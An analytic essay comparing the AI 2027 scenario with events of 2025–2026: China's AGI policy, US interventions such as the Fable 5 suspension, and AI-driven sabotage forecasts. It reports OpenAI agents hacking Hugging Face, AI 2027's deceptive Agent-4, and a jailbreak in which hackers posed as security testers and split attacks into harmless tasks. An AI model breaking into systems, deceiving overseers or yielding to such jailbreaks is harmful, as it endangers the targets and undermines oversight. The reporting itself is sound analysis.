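There is good evidence that China's leaders see AI as a field of strategic competition. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI and called it a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition. He held a second in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1. No other frontier technology has had two sessions, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, saw his attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. In September a top official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States,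 according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

Xi therefore isn't much like the General Secretary in *AI 2027*, who avoids a big AI push until 2026. By then, Xi had been calling AI strategic for eight years. To match the story, he would have to change his mind about what AI is for.

Chinese policy has mostly focused on putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council issued "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. etnet reports that Premier Li Qiang, leading a cabinet study session on the plan in February 2026, called for large-scale commercial use and for new products to develop through market competition. He also called, in passing, for early work on new technical approaches.

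The Politburo's language barely changed during 2026, even though AI improved a great deal. In April it called for "fully" implementing AI Plus and for developing new forms of the smart economy (Xinhua). On July 30, after the releases of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K3, it repeated both calls, with "deeply" in place of "fully" (Jiemian News).

China's proposals for global governance have a similar emphasis. In his Shanghai speech, Xi (2026, *Full text*) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He proposed open development, human control of AI, respect for cultural diversity, and international cooperation. None of these four proposals mentions AGI. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years, and China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 member states. This bid for influence fits Anthropic's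 description of a contest over whose technology the world uses, but China could make it without believing that AGI is coming soon.

### Whether AGI is near

The evidence for the second claim depends partly on translation. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which needn't be as capable as a person. The 2017 plan listed the theory of 通用人工智能 as a research subject. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* treats this as the start of an official pursuit of AGI. In a LessWrong discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one commenter prefers the translation "general-purpose AI".

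The same ambiguity affects Jamestown's evidence from local governments. Beijing's city government published measures in 2023 that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Inner Mongolia and Anhui held national competitions with the term in their names. The Inner Mongolia competition attracted more than 120 companies. But both competitions were about applying the technology, and AGI did not exist in 2023, so the officials who held them probably used "general AI" to mean models like ChatGPT.

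Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the Politburo discussed AGI in April 2023, but adds that China hadn't officially made it a national goal. China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Jamestown argues that the plan still advances AGI, because it makes large general models and AI agents the basis of the future economy. This shows that China is building the kind of AI that might lead to AGI, but not that its leaders expect AGI soon.

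China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, is clearer. It encourages work on AI agents, robots and other technologies, as well as "exploring" ways to develop AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter dismissed the phrase as less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Another pointed out that five-year plans matter more than other documents because the government usually ties officials' promotions to them. Still, officials can follow an instruction to explore without committing to any date or method.

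Officials have also begun to warn about very capable AI. In 2025 China's internet regulator wrote that AI might suddenly leap in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humans for control. On November 16, 2026, the Party's main theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", the process that drives the plot of *AI 2027*, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Some Chinese readers understood the term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. The article may represent only the journal's own view, and it didn't call for slowing down.

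### Whether the first to build it wins

The third claim has the least support. Neither Jamestown nor its opponents quote a Chinese leader saying that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others. Jamestown's best evidence is from the April 2025 study session, where Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The language is competitive, but it refers to AI in general, and a leader might talk about electric cars the same way. Xi also told officials at the session to emphasize applications and to concentrate on making advanced chips and basic software in China.

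China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, has an obvious reason to worry about a decisive American lead. His September 2026 essay on AI named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as sources of new security risks, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. But the threats it describes are already familiar: political disinformation, cyberattacks, espionage and faster military targeting. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* notes that the essay puts social stability first and doesn't mention human extinction.

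China's top economic planning agency has also compared AI to electricity. A country that gets electricity a year late loses some growth but not its independence. But the comparison may understate how much AI matters to Beijing. Arcesati argues in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that the leadership considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology.

### The case that the race is an American story

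The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the AGI race a "powerful, yet misleading narrative." Transformer argues that American companies promoted it for their own benefit. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its comments on President Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to justify every request, including looser copyright rules. Groups funded by technology companies used the same argument against state regulation of AI.

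A claim can be true even if it serves a company's interests, so the case depends more on what China has done. Transformer points out that Beijing hadn't centralized its compute and that Chinese developers spend far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong is stronger evidence than the spending gap that China's leaders aren't racing to AGI, because a country with few chips and less capital would spend less even if it badly wanted AGI.

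Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thinks spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths. China has a strong industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data, but too few advanced chips to rely entirely on ever larger models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise contrasts America's obsession with AGI with China's competition on several fronts. The fronts Kyle Chan of Brookings names are efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

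Some Chinese scientists do want AGI but expect to reach it another way. Zhu Songchun runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the science ministry helped found in 2020. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI has to be able to act in the physical world. Hannas, Chang and Chou found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring this approach alongside large models. If Zhu and Yao are right, putting AI into factories and robots under AI Plus could help China reach AGI. This supports Jamestown's view that Beijing sees AI Plus and AGI as complementary. But this approach would depend less on huge data centers than the race in *AI 2027* does.

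### The case that Beijing is racing, or soon could be

Heads of Chinese AI companies talk openly about AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. A year later Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist described AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". *Trump on superintelligence* reports an impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is an exception.

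Executives don't set national policy, but China's leaders do hear from the industry. Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave the lecture at Li's study session. The engineers Mint describes seem less excited. Some think an existential threat from AI is remote because they are still months or more behind the Americans. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks researchers at American companies may see more dangerous things than their Chinese counterparts do.

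Official secrecy makes it hard to conclude much from omissions in the published texts. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A decision about AGI could also be left out of the official record, and it would be easier to keep secret than an AGI project.

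China's priorities could also change quickly. The Politburo's two study sessions on AI were seven years apart, but the second came soon after R1 showed that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier. A Chinese model that did most of its own research, or an American attack using superhuman hacking, could have a larger effect than R1 did. *AI 2027* predicted that Beijing's priorities would change by mid-2026. Beijing hadn't publicly changed them by December, but the *Qiushi* article suggests that the underlying ideas had reached at least some people in the Party.

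### How Chinese media received *AI 2027*

Chinese-language coverage of *AI 2027* gives limited evidence of how sensitive the subject was. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* covers nine articles, videos and discussions, mostly from the four days after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Going by its descriptions, four of the nine left out the rivalry between the United States and China. One was an article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, which gave a timeline from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to the AI takeover but removed everything about China. A 46-minute video of an interview with two of the scenario's authors stopped before the part about the race with China.

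Most of this coverage reached few people. One blogger retold the story, including the theft of the model and the tension over Taiwan, under the title "A Science Fiction Article", and had 24 views two weeks later. But a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had over 155,000. Users disagreed about whether AGI could come so soon, and many objected to China's role as the villain. Some called the scenario semi-science fiction that might be meant to influence American policy. A commentator on Tencent News jokingly asked of the "China wakes up" chapter whether China hadn't already woken up ahead of schedule.

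The *AI 2027* website stayed accessible in China without special software, even though the scenario includes a coup against the Communist Party. The study suggests watching whether this changes, because a government that saw AGI as a matter of national survival might block such forecasts and promote an official line. Whether the site is blocked is a weak test on its own, because censors mostly go after material that could mobilize large numbers of people. They may have ignored *AI 2027* because few people were reading about it. The writers of the articles may also have made the cuts themselves as a precaution.

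### How a supposed race could become a real one

If Washington assumes that Beijing is racing to AGI, it will restrict chip sales and talk about winning. That gives Chinese leaders more reason to treat AI as a security contest, and Americans then see China's response as confirming their assumption. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, warns that the story of a race for decisive advantage could become self-fulfilling.

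Parts of this process are already visible. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance in AI." At a meeting in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant said the declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures, according to Samm Sacks of New America, who was in the city for the AI conference. CNAS (2026), published in August, recommended an exercise to test how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. It also advised preparing to steal the technology if China got there first. A Chinese official arguing for a crash program could quote that advice.

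By September 2026 Chinese state media were treating American safety proposals as part of the US–China competition. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for moderating the pace of AI development, *China Daily* described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but describe and rank them differently. The suspicion therefore seems to be more about American motives than about the technology. In November, the same week Washington tightened its chip rules, Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit chaired by Xi that the United States was the "world leader in superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

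However, American policy didn't create the rivalry by itself. The 2017 plan and Xi's remarks about winning the global technological competition came years before the sweeping American chip controls of October 2022. China would probably want to lead in AI whatever the United States did. The controls and the talk of dominance are more likely to affect whether China's leaders come to believe the third claim, that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

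Americans who believe that China is racing to build AGI often know little about Chinese policy. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes people in the AI industry who say they aren't China experts and then defend an American strategy that depends on what China will do. If they are wrong that China is racing, they may persuade it to start. Assuming that China isn't racing is also risky, because Americans could then miss the change of mind that *AI 2027* describes.

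## US government intervention in AI companies

In *AI 2027*, the US government gains control over OpenBrain in stages, mostly through the company's defense contract and mostly after China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The real US government intervened sooner, in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for every customer, although nobody had reported a theft of their weights.

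### Contract terms or a state project

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the Pentagon starts buying much more from OpenBrain in late 2026, for hacking, data analysis and research, though Pentagon procurement rules slow the work. Changes to OpenBrain's contract in 2027 add the stricter security terms, the clearances and the oversight committee. The government's security staff and the wiretaps don't depend on the contract. Officials and the company also agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. In October 2027 the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down when employees protest.

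OpenBrain cooperates because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it. In return, it gets the president's support, so when trailing American companies lobby in July for rules that would slow OpenBrain, they fail.

Aschenbrenner's government project would go much further, bringing rival companies together under the government, whereas OpenBrain remains a private company with officials on one of its committees. The Pentagon can renegotiate a contract quietly within weeks, but a joint venture of rival companies would need their consent and probably money from Congress. Aschenbrenner expected such a project by 2027 or 2028, so its absence at the end of 2026 doesn't refute his forecast.

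### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from 1950, the first year of the Korean War. It is best known for letting the president put defense orders first. A company that receives a *priority-rated* order is still paid, but it usually has to accept the order, fill it ahead of commercial orders and pass the rating on to its suppliers. The act also lets the president *allocate* scarce materials, services and facilities. Before controlling the civilian market in a material this way, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defense needs without serious disruption to that market. Other parts of the act let agencies finance production and collect information from industry.

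The Biden administration had already used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI developers report the results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirement on his first day back in office.

The White House's contingency plan in *AI 2027* is far more ambitious. To raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent, the government would have to take three-fifths of the compute owned by OpenBrain's domestic competitors. The original DPA let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A president would therefore have a weak legal case for simply giving one company's data centers to another.

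Priority-rated orders might achieve much of the same result. The Pentagon could buy computing time for OpenBrain's research, and the data centers' owners would have to serve OpenBrain before other customers. It is less clear whether they would also have to put OpenBrain ahead of their own researchers, and no court has ruled on an order like this.

The limits written into the Defense Production Act may matter less than how presidents interpret it. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the act into a general tool of economic intervention by stretching the meaning of national defense.

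### Contracts and investments in 2025

The second Trump administration spent most of 2025 buying and promoting AI. In July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, small sums for companies of their size. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same month, mainly aimed to remove obstacles to the industry. It also called for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing in a national emergency. These agreements would give the government by contract some of what *AI 2027* predicts it will take under the Defense Production Act. The plan also assigned CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to check leading models for national security risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor test their models.

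In August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. In November it launched the Genesis Mission through an executive order directing the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science using the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. Unlike the project Aschenbrenner had in mind, the mission applies AI to scientific problems and leaves the companies separate.

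### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first serious conflict was over how the military could use the AI it had bought. In February 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a version of its model without the safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic declined, and the Pentagon labeled it a "supply-chain risk". The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

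Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said publicly that month that the Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company remove the safeguards. He called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated its model as essential to national security. The DPA threat was also legally doubtful, because the rules for priority-rated orders let a company refuse to supply something it doesn't normally offer, and Anthropic could have argued that it didn't normally offer a model without safeguards. The Pentagon never tested the point. Anthropic sued over the label, and the case was still unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

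OpenBrain never refuses the Pentagon anything important, so *AI 2027* doesn't explore what happens when a developer says no. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic because it had contracts with three other developers. If one company were many months ahead of the rest, as OpenBrain is, the Pentagon would lose more by dropping it and would be more tempted to use the Defense Production Act (DPA).

### The voluntary testing order

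The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded the administration that it needed to see such models before their release. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned executive order. An early draft would have made pre-release access mandatory, while a later version asked for 90 days of access. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

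The order he signed on June 2 asks developers for up to 30 days of access before they give a model to other trusted partners. It applies only to models that pass a threshold for hacking ability, which the government sets with a classified test. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the government helps choose the partners who get early access. Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could fit it into their other preparations without delaying a release. "In the AI race, every day counts," he wrote, as quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

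The order says that its section on testing does not authorize mandatory licensing. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, suggests that participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk damage to its reputation and more scrutiny on national security grounds. Juan Londoño, an analyst at Cato, told The Register that the government could use measures such as its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

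Officials finished the detailed framework in August but hadn't published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) couldn't tell which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. In the scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Britain uninformed by defining "deployment" narrowly, and secret American rules could have the same effect. In reality, Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Claude Fable 5 before its launch.

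### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 worldwide on June 9. It had the same underlying abilities as the more restricted Mythos 5, but with stronger safeguards. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the company received an order under export control law to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

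Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying, even though the government hadn't told it to shut them down for Americans. A service with hundreds of millions of users can't easily check each user's nationality within an evening. The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later, on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

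*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had triggered the order by getting Fable 5 to give information about how to carry out a cyberattack. (DeepLearning.AI discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.) Officials feared that hostile users could bypass the model's safeguards in the same way. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific piece of software and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

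Outsiders can't determine how serious the problem was, since the government's letter gave no details and most of the technical account comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also raises the suspicion that politics played a part. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted. But the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. The concern about hacking therefore wasn't confined to one company, though only Anthropic received a binding order.

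Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by accepting more oversight. It added safeguards that redirect some hacking-related requests to an older model. It also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on procedures for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its leading models before release, as the June 2 order had asked companies to do voluntarily. It also had commercial reasons to settle, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors would worry that the government could switch off its products.

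The legal tool behind the June order could matter more than the 18-day suspension. Under export control law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a *deemed export*, which may need a license. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation and advises AI developers to consider whether they need nationality-based user controls. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's foreign researchers start losing access in May 2027 under the clearance rules in its defense contract. The June order, by contrast, cut off Anthropic's foreign employees the same day, and the company had no contract to renegotiate.

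### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the government was also worried about AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. On September 29 the heads of leading technology companies met Trump and signed a one-page White House accord for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). They also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

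Trump called these commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force, and the controls listed by CBS News do not include government inspections. Vice President JD Vance said at the event that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which here means any AI, however limited.

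The next day an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier. States have meanwhile passed binding laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

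On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the existing laws that apply to it, according to Lebanon24, a news site summarizing *Wall Street Journal* reporting. It will also review how companies report break-ins and bypassed safeguards to the government. It is supposed to avoid proposing rules that would hold back innovation.

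The Force's published tasks are to coordinate and advise, so it resembles *AI 2027* less than having an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy might suggest. A separate Justice Department task force, announced on November 5, is closer to the scenario's concerns. One of its jobs is to keep foreign states from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Engadget also expects the Democrats, who had just won majorities in Congress, to investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. In *AI 2027*, Congress first issues subpoenas in October 2027, after the leak about Agent-4.

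### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

In November the administration intervened in Nvidia's choice of CEO. Jensen Huang had resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Trump said he had "convinced them" to bring Huang back, according to *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026).

The *Washington Post*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act (DPA) as leverage. The act doesn't let the government appoint a chief executive. But an unnamed official told the *Post* that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would cut the company's profits. The Pentagon denied that the discussions took place.

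Bill Greenwalt, a DPA expert at the American Enterprise Institute, questioned the legal basis for such a threat. Peter Harrell, a lawyer at Georgetown University, thought the reported talks fitted an administration that would rather give orders to particular companies than write rules for all, according to HeadTopics' *Pentagon Denies Plan to Use Korean War Law* (2026).

Even without the disputed DPA talks, the episode is strange by the standards of *AI 2027*. A government worried mainly about Chinese espionage would have had reason to welcome Huang's departure, or at least to wait for an investigation. According to HeadTopics, Trump and Vance wanted him back to calm the stock market, and officials feared that losing him would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

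### Forecast and record compared

| | *AI 2027* | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Defense contracts grow in late 2026; tighter control starts in February 2027 | Defense contracts in July 2025; a binding order against two models in June 2026 |
| Motive | Theft by China, fear of losing the lead, then signs that the AI is deceptive | Military use of AI, hacking with AI, the stock market and the American lead |
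| Instrument | Contract terms, officials inside the company, clearances and wiretaps | A procurement ban, an export control order, voluntary agreements and pressure on a board |
| Target | The leading developer, which gets protection in return | Several developers and Nvidia, with the harshest measures against Anthropic |

Judging by the table, Washington appears to have intervened earlier than forecast, but more through bargaining, procurement and politics than through control of the companies' security. The claim about timing is mostly right. In *AI 2027*, the government first gets a formal say in whether a model keeps running when the oversight committee meets in October 2027, 16 months after the Fable order. The contracts are weaker evidence of early intervention, because in the story the Pentagon increases its spending in late 2026 and may already have been a customer.

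The claim about methods fits the dispute over safeguards, the accord and Huang's return. It fits the Fable order less well, because the order was compulsory and the government justified it on national security grounds, even though bargaining ended it. The order controlled who could use the models but did nothing to protect the weights from theft. Bargaining is also consistent with *AI 2027*, in which the government gets much of what it wants by changing a contract.

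The absence of these security measures so far is also weak evidence against the scenario, because most of them aren't due until after the theft, and outsiders might not learn of wiretaps or intelligence officers inside a company. The Force's report is due around February 2027, when the White House in the scenario begins to increase its control over OpenBrain.

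## Sabotage, attacks on data centers and Taiwan

In *AI 2027*, the cyberattacks that the president orders on DeepCent in February 2027 do little damage at first, but by December American sabotage has cut DeepCent's research speed by 40 percent. The Pentagon also plans strikes on Chinese data centers, and hawks in Beijing want action against Taiwan, but neither side has used force by the time the story branches.

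In the real world, armed forces were already attacking data centers in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026. Those wars weren't about AI, but they show how such attacks work.

### How much sabotage slows each side

Dean expects the first sabotage in 2026 to be minor data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into a rival's training data. After the theft of Agent-2, both sides attack harder. They stay covert at first, because a hidden bug can delay the victim's research for weeks or months. Later, with relations already bad, they worry less about getting caught. Each side's AI also keeps finding and fixing flaws in that side's defenses.

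The outcome depends largely on whose AI is better at hacking. Dean measures hacking ability by the *hacking horizon*. An AI with a horizon of five hours can do half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals five hours, at no greater cost than the team.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
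| DeepCent's hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| OpenBrain's advantage | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |
| Research speed DeepCent loses to sabotage | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Research speed OpenBrain loses to sabotage | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The last two rows give the percentage by which sabotage reduces each company's research progress multiplier. In December 2027 DeepCent's multiplier is 200 after a 40 percent loss, so it would have been 333 without sabotage. OpenBrain's is 1,000 and would have been 1,053.

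Dean's example of the measure doesn't match his table. In a footnote, he says that China slowed OpenBrain to a multiplier of 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have had 27.78. That is a loss of 10 percent, but the table lists 3 percent, which would make the multiplier without sabotage 25.8. DeepCent's loss for the same month is 10 percent, so Dean may have read the wrong row.

The error makes little difference to the story, and even the 40 percent loss doesn't decide the race. With no sabotage on either side, OpenBrain would still have about three times DeepCent's multiplier in December 2027, compared with five times in the forecast.

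Dean checked the December figure against a workshop poll of ten people, the same group that estimated the chances of detecting a weight theft. Respondents imagined a cyberwar in which China's AI had a hacking horizon of one day, and estimated how long a horizon American AI would need for sabotage to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. The average answer was 23 days. Gaining one month in three means slowing China by about a third, and Dean concludes that this takes a 10- to 50-fold advantage. OpenBrain has a 50-fold advantage in December 2027, so a 40 percent loss is consistent with the poll.

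This is weak evidence for such a specific number. One very high answer can pull up the average of ten answers. The question was also about AI that can do days of work, whereas by December 2027 DeepCent's AI can do tasks that would take a team of five about two years. A 50-fold advantage may not mean the same thing when the defender is that capable. Dean himself tentatively expects defense to gain the advantage in 2028.

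DeepCent suffers most from sabotage in the month when it reaches SL5. This is possible because SL5 describes protection against theft. A thief has to get terabytes out of a data center, while a saboteur only has to get a small piece of code in. Cutting a site off from outside networks makes that harder but doesn't rule it out. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached their isolated control systems on portable drives.

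China never slows OpenBrain by more than 5 percent, even though American computing is spread over many sites and less well protected for much of 2027. Dean attributes the small slowdown to China's weaker hacking AI.

### Forecast and measured hacking ability

The five-hour horizon for December 2026 is based on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve them. Dean expected the best AI to solve them all by the end of 2026, with up to ten attempts at each. Competition problems are easier than real hacking because they are clearly defined and always have a solution. He assumed that a team doing real work would try about five approaches before one succeeded, so he divided the longest time, 25 hours, by five to get the horizon.

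In April 2026 Britain's AISI reported that a model had completed a simulated attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Dean's forecast for the end of the year describes a slightly longer task, one that would take a team of five people five hours, or 25 hours of work in total.

AISI's result also comes from a single exercise, which the model had to complete only once. To meet Dean's definition, an AI would have to succeed at half of all hacking tasks of that length, as cheaply as people. If the exercise was as hard as a typical real attack, the result would correspond to a horizon of about four hours. If it was more like a competition problem, Dean's method would reduce this to about 50 minutes. His figures for December 2025 and December 2026 imply about an hour and a half for April, which is between the two, so the test is consistent with the forecast but can't show that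 AI was ahead of it.

Dean's gap between the two countries also looks about right. By his figures, OpenBrain reaches a two-hour horizon around June 2026 and DeepCent six months later, in December. Barry's estimate for Epoch AI put open models, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind in hacking. But that estimate compares released models, while Dean's figures include internal ones.

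In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model, Claude, in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Some of Claude's output was wrong, including login details that didn't work.

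This account comes from Anthropic, and the hackers were trying to get information rather than damage anything. But the campaign complicates Dean's forecast that each country will attack with its own AI, because the Chinese hackers used an American model and so weren't limited to what Chinese models could do. American companies can reduce this risk by blocking such users or by keeping the models that are best at hacking in-house, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

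### Planned strikes on data centers

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centers as a last resort. The idea comes up again in October 2027, when OpenBrain's oversight committee has to decide what to do about Agent-4. Those who want to continue argue that slowing down would give away the American lead unless the government could sabotage China's project or agree to a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely, and sabotage on that scale would probably require strikes.

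China's project would be an easier target than the American one in some ways, because more than half of its computing power is in the Tianwan zone by August 2027, and 70 percent by December. A successful attack on the zone could do more damage than a year of hacking. Closing the zone's outside connections protects it from hackers but not from missiles. But China could concentrate its air defenses there, and the zone is next to the world's largest nuclear power plant. An attack that damaged the reactors could spread radiation, and Beijing might respond as if it had been a nuclear attack.

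American computing is more dispersed than China's. OpenBrain alone uses three huge data centers to run copies of Agent-2 and two more to keep training it. China would have to hit many places across an ocean to stop the work. But more sites also mean more entrances to guard against spies and more systems to protect from hackers. China avoids this problem by leaving chips at poorly protected sites out of its project, but it gives up some of the computing power it needs.

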